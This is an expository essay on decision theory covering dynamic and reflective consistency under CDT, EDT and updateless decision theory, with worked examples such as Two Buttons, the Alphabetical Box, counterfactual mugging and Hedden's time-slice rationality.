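Schwarz's *Two Buttons* violates the continuation principle. The agent first decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. A predictor that the agent is certain is right has wired them as follows:

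| Plan | Predictor expected only the first press | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

Pressing both is the only ratifiable plan. An agent that planned to press only the first button would expect $12 from that plan but $15 from pressing neither. An agent with either of the remaining plans would expect $0 but could get $10 by pressing both. Once the agent has pressed the first button, however, pressing neither is no longer possible, so leaving the second button alone becomes ratifiable. That is worth $12, while pressing the second button is worth only $10. Under best-equilibrium CDT, the agent must therefore leave the second button alone, even though pressing both was the only plan it could have chosen.

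Permissive CDT always satisfies the continuation principle. If a plan is best on the supposition that the agent chooses it, it is at least as good as every other plan that begins the same way. After the agent has carried out the first steps, only those plans remain, so the rest of the plan is still among the best. New options can become ratifiable once the other plans are gone, as in Two Buttons, but permissive CDT doesn't require the agent to take the best of them.

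The implementation principle is harder to guarantee, even for permissive CDT. In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz describes an agent in front of two doors. The left door leads to $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and the agent may take one. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever box she thinks the agent would take, and nothing in the other.

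Suppose the agent plans to go left and has no idea which box it would have taken if it had gone right. The $10 is equally likely to be in either box, so going right and taking a particular box, black or white, is worth $5 to the agent. Going left is therefore the best plan. But if the agent considers only its first step, it expects that if it went right, it would take some box and almost certainly find $10 there. So going left is not the best first step, although it is part of the best plan.

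| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Holds, except in unusual cases such as the two doors | Fails in Newcomb Insurance |
| Continuation | Holds | Fails in Two Buttons |

The exception arises because the agent doesn't know how it would break a tie between the boxes. Schwarz proves that permissive CDT satisfies the implementation principle when an agent always knows what it would do after each possible move. The proof also requires a debatable assumption about how the agent infers what it would do from what it will do.

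### Gallow's three boxes

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2021) describes a sequence of choices in which a CDT agent would benefit from binding itself. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. It may then keep that box or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has guessed which box the agent will end up with. It is right 80% of the time, and each of the two wrong guesses has a 10% chance. The predicted box is empty, the next box contains $100, and the remaining box contains a bill for $100.

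Suppose that the agent has picked A and thinks it will keep it with probability a. The probability that the predictor expected A is then 0.1 + 0.7a, the probability that it expected B is 0.8 − 0.7a, and the probability that it expected C is 0.1. This gives:

- Keep A: −100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70
- Pay for B: 100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 − 60 = 70a − 60

Paying is better by $10 whatever the value of a, so both forms of CDT require it. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so the agent pays to switch whichever box it picks first. Its final box is worth $0 on average, so its average loss is $60. It could have had that box for free by picking it first. An agent that never switched would break even on average, so before the prediction a CDT agent would pay up to $60 to bind itself to keep its first box.

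Gallow accepts that CDT requires the agent to switch and compares the result to a tragedy of the commons, where everyone acts rationally but ends up worse off. The agent's earlier and later selves choose separately and cannot coordinate, and an agent that could bind itself would avoid the loss. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that such a tragedy cannot arise between people who all care only about the total good, and both of the agent's selves want the same total payoff. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect and the agent picks A, then A contains the bill if the agent will switch and is empty if the agent will keep A.

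Gallow argues that the usual defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem is unavailable here, because someone who didn't switch would earn more in exactly the same environment. The three boxes do hold the same set of contents for everyone, but the box a CDT agent picks first usually contains the bill.

This agent violates neither principle, and so passes both tests of dynamic consistency, because it has no choosable plan. Each plan to keep a box makes the next box look better, and each plan to switch costs $60 more than picking the final box at the start. The agent would still pay to bind itself. By contrast, the best-equilibrium agent in Newcomb Insurance fails one of the tests and would pay to be unable to bind itself.

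Gallow's agent passes only because the principles don't cover agents that can't settle on a plan. If the agent could pick its first box at random, then picking at random and keeping that box would be a plan it could choose. But if the predictor could foresee the random pick, the agent would want to switch once it saw which box it had. Schwarz concedes that this comes close to violating the continuation principle, but says he meant it only for sequences in which the agent learns nothing relevant along the way.

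### Whether the agent wants another procedure

If dynamic consistency means satisfying the implementation principle, the best-equilibrium agent in Newcomb Insurance is dynamically inconsistent. Before the prediction, it nevertheless has no reason to want a different procedure, although Yudkowsky's inclusion claim implies that it should want one. It gets $125 with its own procedure, and no other would do better, because the Predictor would leave the box empty for any agent that was going to two-box and bet on error. An EDT agent also gets $125.

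Schwarz shows more generally that, apart from unusual cases like the two doors, best-equilibrium CDT violates the implementation principle only when control over the whole sequence would be a sign that the agent has worse options. In those cases, the agent's inability to follow its plan gives it no reason to want that control.

A defender of Yudkowsky's claim could reply that the agent wants another procedure once the Predictor has acted. It then believes that the box is full, and it would gain $50 if it were an agent that two-boxed and bet on error. A causal theorist can't easily dismiss this wish, since CDT treats the prediction as fixed. So the counterexample works only if the agent reflects before the prediction. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a CDT agent wants another procedure before the prediction but not afterwards.

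Another reply is that the agent was never inconsistent, because it never chooses among whole plans. If it could choose among them, the Predictor would have taken that into account, and the agent would be facing a different problem. Weirich's defense of CDT against Ahmed provides a basis for this reply. He argues that an agent directly controls only its present choice, so we should judge a sequence by judging each choice in it, not by comparing it with other sequences.

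Schwarz considers a test of consistency that would avoid the hypothetical choice. The test would take the plan with the highest expected utility given the agent's actual beliefs, and require each step of that plan to be best when its time comes. But an agent that expects to one-box ranks "two-box and bet on error" highest, at $175. If it then two-boxes, it learns that the box is empty and that a bet on error would lose $25. Changing its mind at that point is a sensible response to what it has just learned about its own choice, and should not count as inconsistency.

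The hypothetical choice is harmless when being able to choose a whole plan would not change what the agent is offered. The risk-averse agent in Yudkowsky's switch game meets this condition, because the dice don't depend on how it makes its decisions. Schwarz suggests that people have such cases in mind when they find the implementation principle plausible. If we restrict the principle to these cases, Newcomb Insurance is no longer a case of dynamic inconsistency, so it does not refute Yudkowsky's claim. If we apply the principle everywhere, the best-equilibrium agent is dynamically inconsistent, but before the prediction it could not gain anything by deciding differently.

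## Procedures rewarded as such, and procedures that approve of themselves trivially

The dynamically inconsistent agent in Newcomb Insurance has no reason, before the prediction, to want another procedure. Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box is the reverse case, in which the agent never departs from a plan but would gladly replace its procedure.

### The Alphabetical Box

A powerful being sets two boxes in front of a parent. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. The parent must choose by the rule "take whichever option comes first in alphabetical order", or the being will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter. The being can read the parent's thoughts, so taking box A in order to save her is not enough.

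Suppose the parent maximizes expected utility and values the daughter's life as much as $10 million.

| How the parent decides | Box taken | Daughter | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected utility, hoping to satisfy the being | A | Dies | $1,000 |
| By expected utility, expecting the worst | B | Dies | $2,000 |
| Alphabetically | A | Lives | $10,001,000 |

A human parent may be unable to comply, since people can't stop themselves from thinking about consequences. But a program that can edit its own code could add a one-time exception telling it to choose alphabetically without calculating anything. If it saw the problem coming, it would pay up to $9,999,000 to make the edit, so it is reflectively inconsistent.

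It is also dynamically consistent, because it ranks the three results in the table the same way at every moment. If it can edit itself, the plan "make the edit, then take box A" is best by the same values both at the start and when the boxes arrive. If it can't, it plans to take box B and does so. It would not benefit from fixing its later act, since the being demands a particular way of choosing. Binding itself to take box A would cost it $1,000 and leave its daughter to die. A CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem, by contrast, gets everything it wants by fixing its act.

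Yudkowsky does not think this reveals a fault in expected utility maximization, because the being favors one procedure over another even when both lead to the same box. He would think worse of a procedure that did not make the edit when so much was at stake.

Critics still use cases like this. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, to dispute the claim that FDT's followers get more utility. A commenter replied that someone could invent such a law against any theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply, argues that people who object to the idea of fair problems would never apply the same scrutiny to other ways of making decisions. A law against believing in FDT would give people a reason to abandon it, but it would be no evidence that FDT gives bad advice about anything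 else. Greene compares this kind of argument to calling a flu treatment ineffective because someone poisoned all the patients who took it.

### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky therefore needs a way to exclude problems like the Alphabetical Box. It is not enough to require that the agent systematically and foreseeably does worse than others. In one of his examples, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A chewer who knows she has the gene expects to do much worse than most people who avoid gum. This gives her no reason to wish for a different procedure, though she may wish she had different genes.

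His remedy is to consider only fair problems, in which all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whatever algorithm produced the decision. He calls such problems *algorithm-invariant*. The Alphabetical Box fails this condition because two agents can both take box A and only one saves the child.

The condition has to apply to how the problem works, not just to its results so far. Suppose everyone who has chosen vaccine A was sick for a week, and everyone who has chosen vaccine B was sick for a month. Equal decisions have always had equal results, but perhaps vaccine B makes people with a rare genotype sick for only a day, and none of them has tried it. Yudkowsky therefore requires that the rules of the problem refer to the agent only through the choices it makes, or would make, in decisions it actually faces there. The rules may involve chance. If the Predictor is right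 90% of the time, two one-boxers have the same odds, even though they can end up with different amounts. His later entry, *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017), also lets payoffs depend on an agent's policy.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem does not quite qualify. Nozick specified in a footnote that the Predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin toss therefore does worse than someone who reasons their way to the same choice. Yudkowsky drops this clause and assumes that the Predictor foresees every kind of decision equally well.

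Pettigrew's test of self-recommendation needs no such restriction, because it scores a theory only by which options an agent following it picks, not by how the agent picks them. So the Alphabetical Box makes an expected utility maximizer reflectively inconsistent without making expected utility theory self-undermining.

### Whether Newcomb's problem is fair

Defenders of CDT often conclude that the Predictor rewards predicted irrationality, as Gibbard and Harper did in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis agreed that the riches were "reserved for the irrational" but preferred to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think it causes the reward. He also asked whether one-boxers could consistently deny this conclusion or whether both sides shared it.

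Greene points out that the moral has two readings. It may mean that the Predictor rewards a choice that is in fact irrational. A causal theorist can say this, and should then accept that rational agents end up poorer. Or it may mean that the Predictor rewards irrationality as such, which is false. A Predictor that did so would give the million to someone who takes both boxes for a foolish reason, such as liking the look of the transparent one, but that person gets the same $1,000 as a careful causal theorist.

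The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes, offers a different defense. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits that she would be better off if she were the refusing type, but says that in wishing this she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice. She treats her type as a fixed fact that affects what she is offered, as the gum-chewer treats her gene. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel needs to envy only Irene's decision. Rachel would get the million whatever her reason for refusing the $1,000, so she isn't wishing for a particular gene or background.

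This reply makes Newcomb's problem algorithm-invariant, but a causal theorist may want a narrower standard of fairness. For example, a problem might be fair only if it responds to acts the agent has already performed. This rule has some appeal, since we usually hold people responsible for what they have done and not for what someone expects them to do. The choice of standard largely determines which theory passes.

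| What payoffs may depend on | Example | Agent that no other can systematically beat |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the agent has already performed | Two buttons that pay different sums | A CDT agent |
| Also, what the agent would do in choices it faces | Newcomb's problem | "Gloria" |
| Also, the procedure itself | The Alphabetical Box | None |

Yudkowsky constructs an imaginary agent, Gloria, to fit the second row. For each possible decision, she works out how well agents who make it can expect to do, and then makes the decision with the best expected result. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem and eats vanilla in Newcomb's Soda. No agent can beat her on algorithm-invariant problems that she fully understands, but this follows from her definition. Likewise, the way we chose the first row almost guarantees that a CDT agent succeeds there.

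So the restriction favors one side, unless there is an independent reason to prefer the wider class. Yudkowsky offers two such reasons. The first is that Gloria loses nothing in the narrower class, where she chooses as a CDT agent would. The second is that ordinary self-interest produces problems of the wider kind. In a case adapted from Parfit, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost her $20 in food and gas. He promises to pay her $100 once he is home, but by then paying will gain him nothing. If the driver is a good judge of character, she will rescue him only if he would in fact pay, and she does so to make $80, not to reward irrationality or even honesty.

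The second argument shows that a good theory cannot dismiss such problems as artificial, but not that real ones are fully fair. Yudkowsky admits that some people may blush more easily because of how they reason, and that others sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. The driver's decision would therefore depend on the man's procedure and beliefs as well as on what he would do.

### Where the line is hard to draw

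Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge is a test case for the definition. It pays $1,000,000 to agents who would take both boxes in the original problem, so the payout depends only on what an agent would do, not on why. But it is unfair by the strict 2010 rule, because an agent in Revenge may never face the original problem.

But if an agent knows that it will face both problems, we can treat them as one large problem that satisfies the rule. If the predictions are perfect, an agent that one-boxes in the original gets $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in Revenge, for a total of $1,001,000. An agent that two-boxes in the original gets $1,000 and then $1,001,000, for a total of $1,002,000. Gloria would therefore two-box in the original. So even in fair problems, whether an agent should want to be a one-boxer depends on what else it will face.

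A rule can also single out one agent without mentioning any procedure. Suppose a copy of an agent sits in the next room, and a referee fines anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The fine depends only on what people choose, yet the copied agent always pays it and everyone else can avoid it. We could make this problem fair by giving each player a copy of itself, but it is unclear how to find the fair version of every such problem.

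MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, notes that Soares and Yudkowsky could not define the class of fair problems, and argues that success in an undefined class is weak support for a theory. He adds that citing FDT's success in the classic problems begs the question, since each side has its own account of which choice has the higher expected utility. This is a good objection to inferring that FDT identifies the rational act because FDT agents do better in fair problems. It has less force against the charge that CDT is reflectively inconsistent, because a CDT agent that knows about Newcomb's problem in advance uses its own account of expected utility to decide that it would rather be a one-boxer.

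MacAskill would accept that result but, like the causal theorist who treats CDT as a standard for acts, deny that it reveals a fault. He would apply the same standard separately to dispositions, so two-boxing might be the right act even though one-boxing is the right disposition. Yudkowsky claims only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes realistic ones, not that he has shown it to be irrational.

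### Approval that comes too easily

An agent can also pass the test for reasons unrelated to the quality of its procedure. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money could persuade it to think differently. Before Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor, switching to one-boxing would gain the agent $999,000, so it keeps its procedure if it values being a CDT agent at more than that. If it values this at $2 million, it passes when box B might hold the usual $1 million but would switch if the box might hold $5 million. To pass at any stakes, it must value its way of thinking above any possible payoff.

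Yudkowsky calls this agent trivially consistent. An agent with any procedure, however bad, would also pass if we gave it the same pride, so the pass comes from the agent's values. The fairness restriction could exclude such cases if we applied it to utilities instead of money, because the proud agent values identical decisions differently when different procedures produce them.

People can produce the same effect without feeling any pride. Gibbard and Harper describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which each subject sees what is in box B before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million subjects, 10,000 found $1,000,000, and all but 100 of these left the $1,000 behind. Gibbard and Harper think leaving the $1,000 is absurd and conclude that something must be wrong with the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers get rich. Yudkowsky replies that they are judging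 each decision by the theory they already hold. Anyone who rejects a new procedure whenever its advice looks wrong under the old one will never change procedures, so a useful test has to compare the outcomes of having each procedure.

Even a badly flawed agent may be able to make this comparison. Abby, another of Yudkowsky's characters, chooses sensibly except when she has exactly four options. Then she takes the one that comes first alphabetically. Offered four lotteries, she picks "eight percent chance of winning $100", worth $8, over "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000", worth $9,000. If she compares her procedure with one that lacks this quirk, she has only two options, so she can see that the other would make her richer. But if she had to choose among four procedures, she would presumably pick the one whose name comes first alphabetically.

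An agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option has no such opening. Yudkowsky jokes that it is consistent under reflection because no decision theory has a name that comes before "alphabetical". Its consistency depends only on what the other theories are called.

A theory that permits every option passes Pettigrew's test just as easily. But it also permits adopting any rival theory, so its user, unlike the alphabetizer, has no reason to keep it.

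### Permitting itself and permitting only itself

A *satisficer* is a more moderate example. It accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold and doesn't look for the best. Suppose its threshold is 10, and it can build either a copy of itself, with an expected utility of 12, or a maximizer, with an expected utility of 20. It approves both because both exceed the threshold.

The satisficer doesn't need a different procedure by its own rule, because keeping its present one is worth 12. It is therefore reflectively consistent here, both in Yudkowsky's sense and in the weaker sense of approving similar successors. But satisficing isn't reflectively stable, because the satisficer would also approve a successor that maximizes. Satisficing does tile in this choice, since the agent has no motive to abandon it.

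All of this depends on the numbers.

| Value of a copy | Value of a maximizer | Approves a copy | Approves a maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 20 | No | Yes |

The second row might describe a maximizer that uses too many resources searching for the best option. The satisficer in the third row does want another procedure.

The difference between a procedure that approves of itself and one that approves only of itself matters more when the choice recurs. Suppose that each generation faces the choice in the first row, and that a satisficer picks between acceptable successors by tossing a fair coin. A maximizer always builds another maximizer, because 20 is more than 12. The chance that the line still consists of satisficers is therefore 1/2 after one generation and 1/1,024 after ten, even though every satisficer finds a satisficing successor acceptable.

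| Agent or theory | Permits itself? | Permits rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory that permits everything | Yes | Yes, all of them |
| Satisficer, in the first row above | Yes | Yes, if they are worth at least 10 |
| Savage-style expected utility, in Pettigrew's test | Yes | Only if their picks are equally good |
| Alphabetizer | Yes | No |
| Causal agent with unlimited pride | Yes | No |
| Ordinary CDT agent on the Thursday before Newcomb's problem | No | Yes |
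| Expected utility maximizer before the Alphabetical Box | No | Yes |

An agent that permits only its own procedure is likely to keep it, so this stricter standard helps predict whether a system that can rewrite itself will change its procedure. But meeting the standard isn't evidence that a procedure is good, since the alphabetizer meets it and the satisficer doesn't.

A failure can tell us more if the test excludes rewards for the procedure itself. In an unfair problem, the failure may show only that somebody rewards or penalizes agents for the procedure they use. When a theory undermines itself in Pettigrew's test, the choices it leads to rank below a rival's by its own standard. When an agent is reflectively inconsistent in a fair problem, it expects to gain by being disposed to decide differently. MacAskill and Greene disagree on the further question of whether the act it would otherwise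 have chosen is irrational.

Arbital extends its point about stable goals to prior probabilities, the beliefs an agent starts from before it has any evidence. An agent will by default build successors with its own prior, because it expects, judging by that prior, that any other prior would lead to worse choices. An AI that plays poker badly has a reason to improve, but an AI whose prior leads it to give money to any stranger who promises an astronomically large reward will see nothing to correct and will build successors that do the same.

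## Counterfactual mugging: agreeing with the earlier plan and still wanting a rewrite

Most agents use their prior only as a starting point and choose by their updated beliefs once evidence comes in. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, these agents refuse to do something they would earlier have paid to make themselves do.

In counterfactual mugging, as described in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this when the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money.

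| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Value before the toss | Value once the agent sees heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | $100 | $45 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy as long as Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly more than 55% of the time.

### Why standard updating produces the reversal

After the coin lands heads, a CDT agent refuses to pay because paying can't cause it to receive anything. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows how the coin landed, so paying isn't evidence of any reward. Yet if either agent heard about the game early enough, it would give up as much as $45 to guarantee that it would pay.

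Neither agent's values change, and neither weighs risks unusually. Both maximize expected utility and update by the standard rule, like the agents who kept to their plans at the urn in the first section. But that result also requires that what the agent does after one piece of news has no effect on what it would get if the news were different. The urn met this condition, so the green term canceled. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to heads determines its payoff after tails. The expected value of paying includes 0.5 × $100 from tails and that of refusing does not, so this term doesn't cancel, but updating on heads removes it.

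CDT and EDT differ on how late an agent can be and still want to bind itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega predicts by copying the agent at some point and simulating the copy. Before the copying, a CDT agent values a commitment to pay at $45, because the copy will inherit the commitment. After the copying, it sees only an even chance of losing $10, so it would refuse to commit even before seeing the coin. An EDT agent still values the commitment at $45 until it learns the result of the flip, provided it regards its own choice as strong evidence of what the copy does.

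A CDT agent could defend changing its mind as it did in Newcomb's problem, by pointing out that an early commitment affects the copy and a late payment does not. An EDT agent cannot use this defense, because it still ranks "pay if heads" first between the copying and the announcement, when it can no longer affect what Omega predicts. After hearing "heads", it ranks paying last. EDT is therefore dynamically inconsistent here, while CDT's consistency again depends on whether the plan is an act or an intention that the copy will share.

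Both agents would also prefer a different procedure if they thought about the game early enough. Yudkowsky's strict definition of fairness from 2010 would exclude this preference, because if the coin lands tails, Omega rewards the agent for how it would respond to a request it never receives. His later definition counts the problem as fair because it lets payoffs depend on the agent's whole policy.

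LessWrong describes one way for the agents to avoid the conflict. An agent that sees heads and hears Omega's request might be Omega's simulated copy, in which case paying would earn the original $100. A CDT agent that cares about the original's money will pay if it thinks the probability of being the copy is above 1/11. The refusals above therefore depend on the agent being nearly certain that it is not the copy.

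### Choosing by the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps the tails term in the calculation even after the agent sees heads. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the agent as a program whose input is all its memories and sensory data. The program compares possible outputs by what would follow from each one everywhere the program is run or predicted on that input. Counterfactual mugging can then be written as a few lines of code in which the program's answer to "heads" appears twice, once when the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money, and once when it lands tails and Omega predicts that answer.

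Demski and colleagues give formulas for two versions of the theory, now called UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Here E is an expectation under the agent's prior, u is utility, o is an observation, a is an action, and π is a policy, which assigns an action to every observation.

| Theory | What the agent does on observing o |
|---|---|
| EDT | The action a with the highest E(u given o, and that the agent does a) |
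| UDT 1.0 | The action a with the highest E(u given that the agent's response to o is a) |
| UDT 1.1 | Whatever π prescribes for o, where π has the highest E(u given that the agent's policy is π) |

UDT 1.0 is thus EDT without the update on o. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT 1.0 agent values paying at $45 and refusing at $0 even after seeing the coin land heads, so it pays. It makes the same comparison before and after the toss, so it places no value on an offer to fix its response early. It also pays if it first hears about the game after the coin has landed heads and so never had a chance to commit.

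The agent still uses what it sees. Dai imagines an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws balls one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red and receives a score for accuracy. The best policy is to answer 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two, and so on, as an agent that updates would. Here, the agent's answer after one series of draws doesn't affect its score in any other, so judging by the prior and judging by updated beliefs lead to the same answers.

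Choosing updatelessly can also mean refusing to pay. The Alignment Forum post *UDT1.01* describes a house with a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by sending Omega $100. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because the letter means that the house has termites if the agent refuses and doesn't if it pays. But owners who would pay get the letter 99% of the time, so their average loss, including termites, is $199, compared with $100 for owners who would refuse. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99 in advance to stop itself from paying later. UDT 1.0 refuses without any such arrangement, and so does CDT, since sending money has no effect on termites.

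### Updateless and resolute choice

A resolute EDT agent that planned ahead would pay Omega too. But resoluteness concerns which judgment the agent acts on when an earlier one conflicts with a later one, while updatelessness concerns the standpoint from which the agent chooses a policy.

A resolute agent that sees heads updates its beliefs and concludes that it would be better off keeping the $10, but it pays because it lets its earlier plan override this conclusion. An updateless agent chooses by its prior, so it has no conflicting conclusion to override. If it chose "pay" and then reconsidered with updated beliefs, it would need a rule for which conclusion to follow, and updatelessness doesn't supply one.

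The difference affects behavior when an agent hears about the game late.

| Agent | Hears about the game before the copying | Hears after the copying, before seeing the coin | Hears after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT or EDT agent, unable to bind itself | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute agent that plans by CDT | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute agent that plans by EDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
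| Updateless agent | Pays | Pays | Pays |

A resolute agent can only carry out plans it has made, and those plans are only as good as its beliefs and decision theory when it made them. In the second column, resoluteness makes the CDT planner stick to its plan to refuse.

### Two buttons and a lost memory

Demski and colleagues informally describe UDT as keeping the commitment the agent would have chosen if it had thought about its situation in advance. UDT 1.0 sometimes has a reason to rewrite itself, even though an agent that keeps such commitments would seem to have none.

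In their example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout. Let q be its prior probability that the other press is green, which is the same whichever button it chooses now.

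| This press | Other press is green | Other press is red | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | $10 | $0 | 10q |
| Red | $0 | $5 | 5(1 − q) |

Red is better whenever q is below one-third. An agent with q = 0.2, for example, values green at $2 and red at $4. It will press red both times and get $5, though it could have had $10.

This depends on the agent treating the two presses as unrelated. If it thought its presses were 90% likely to match, green would be worth $9 and red $4.50. Demski and colleagues also point out that if the two requests looked identical, UDT 1.0 would always press green, because it would be choosing one response for both. The problem arises because "first time" and "second time" are different observations, and UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each separately.

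*UDT1.01* explains the failure by comparing the agent in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing but each take the others' moves as given. "Everyone presses red" is then stable, because a player who switched alone would reduce the payoff from $5 to nothing. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it chooses "green both times", which is worth $10.

If UDT 1.0 works out in advance that it will press red twice, it would pay up to $5 to become UDT 1.1. The EDT agent in counterfactual mugging wants to bind itself because it ranks the same act differently before and after learning how the coin landed. UDT 1.0, by contrast, always uses the same prior, so it gives each press the same value before the experiment as it does at the time. It wants both presses to change together, and would pay nothing to have only the second fixed at green, since that would just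 lose it the $5.

UDT 1.0 fails the first section's test of dynamic consistency here because the test compares whole plans, and "green both times" is the best plan at the start but the agent can't choose it at either press. UDT 1.0 fails only because it can't coordinate its choices. Its judgment doesn't shift as it learns more, but the test doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

Meacham's test of whether a theory recommends itself excuses agents who expect to forget, but that exception doesn't cover a similar case from LessWrong in which nobody forgets anything. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets it choose between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing unless a simulation shows that it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If q is now the probability that the simulated agent takes the $20, taking the $20 is worth 20q and taking the $10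 is worth 10(1 − q). An agent following UDT 1.0 therefore takes the $10 if q is below one-third.

We also can't attribute UDT 1.0's preference for a rewrite to an unfair problem, as we can for an expected utility maximizer in the Alphabetical Box, because the payoffs in the two-button case depend only on which buttons the agent presses. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself in fair problems, but their corresponding theorem for UDT 1.0 requires the assumption that coordination failures like this one don't occur.

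UDT 1.1 needs a lot of computation to achieve its stability. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that receives one observation and takes one action at each step, and counts the policies it would have to compare. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, the agent might have to act in any of 1,023 situations, so there are 2^1,023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. The agent would also have to choose among them at the start, when it knows least about the world and may not foresee every situation. A real agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises, as UDT 1.0 does.

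### Whether an earlier viewpoint has any authority

So far, the EDT agent's reversal has looked like a defect, and updateless choice like a cure. Some philosophers deny that there is anything to cure. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is no different, for judging rationality, from the relation between two people. His view has two parts:

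- *Synchronicity*: what attitudes you ought to have at a time does not directly depend on your attitudes at other times.
- *Impartiality*: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a traveler in New York and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveler. We can know what the duplicates should believe about physics, for example, without settling this, because that depends only on the evidence each now has. Hedden concludes that rational requirements shouldn't mention personal identity over time. He also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental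 state.

The usual objection is that people whose earlier and later judgments don't fit together can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In Hedden's example, someone is 50% confident of E, and 75% confident of H supposing E is true. But if she learns E, she will be only 65% confident of H, which breaks the standard rule for updating. A bookmaker offers her two bets now and a third if E is true. Each seems fair to her when she takes it, and the bookmaker adds a cent each time to persuade her.

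| What happens | First two bets | Third bet | Total, ignoring the cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| E is false | −$5 | Not on offer | −$5 |
| E and H are true | $30 | −$35 | −$5 |
| E is true, H is false | −$70 | $65 | −$5 |

Hedden replies that two people can also act sensibly and reach a result they both dislike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The bettor's loss proves she is irrational only if we already assume that one person's selves must meet a standard that two people need not meet. Hedden grants that her selves, unlike the prisoners, care about each other. But they lose because they disagree about which bets are good, not because they are selfish.

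If this reply works against a sure loss, it works even better in counterfactual mugging, because the agent that refuses after heads keeps its $10 and its later self has nothing to regret.

Hedden's paper concerns beliefs. According to Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a later book by Hedden extends the claim to all requirements of rationality. Critics have looked for exceptions. One suggested that reasoning takes time and must have norms of its own. Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that any such norms would derive from more basic ones about single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one norm that spans time, a requirement to fill in one's partial plans. Even if that is right, it gives little support to paying Omega. An agent with a vague plan to play the game would have to decide what to do after heads, but it could comply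 by deciding to refuse.

DiGiovanni applies the time-slice view to updateless choice. On this view, the earlier and later selves mostly share values but have different evidence, and there is no third perspective that both must accept. DiGiovanni rejects as circular the objection that paying is the best *policy* even from the later self's perspective, because it is best only according to the prior, which represents an uncertainty the later self no longer has.

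The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, argues for paying, using the case of the man stranded in the desert. If the man could rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm unless he paid the driver in the city, he would do it, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the man's mother finds the two of them in the city, and the driver, who is frail and can't hurt anyone, demands that she burn $5. She values her son's survival as much as he does, but he is already safe, so DiGiovanni asks why she would burn the money. On the time-slice view, the man in the city is in the same position as his mother.

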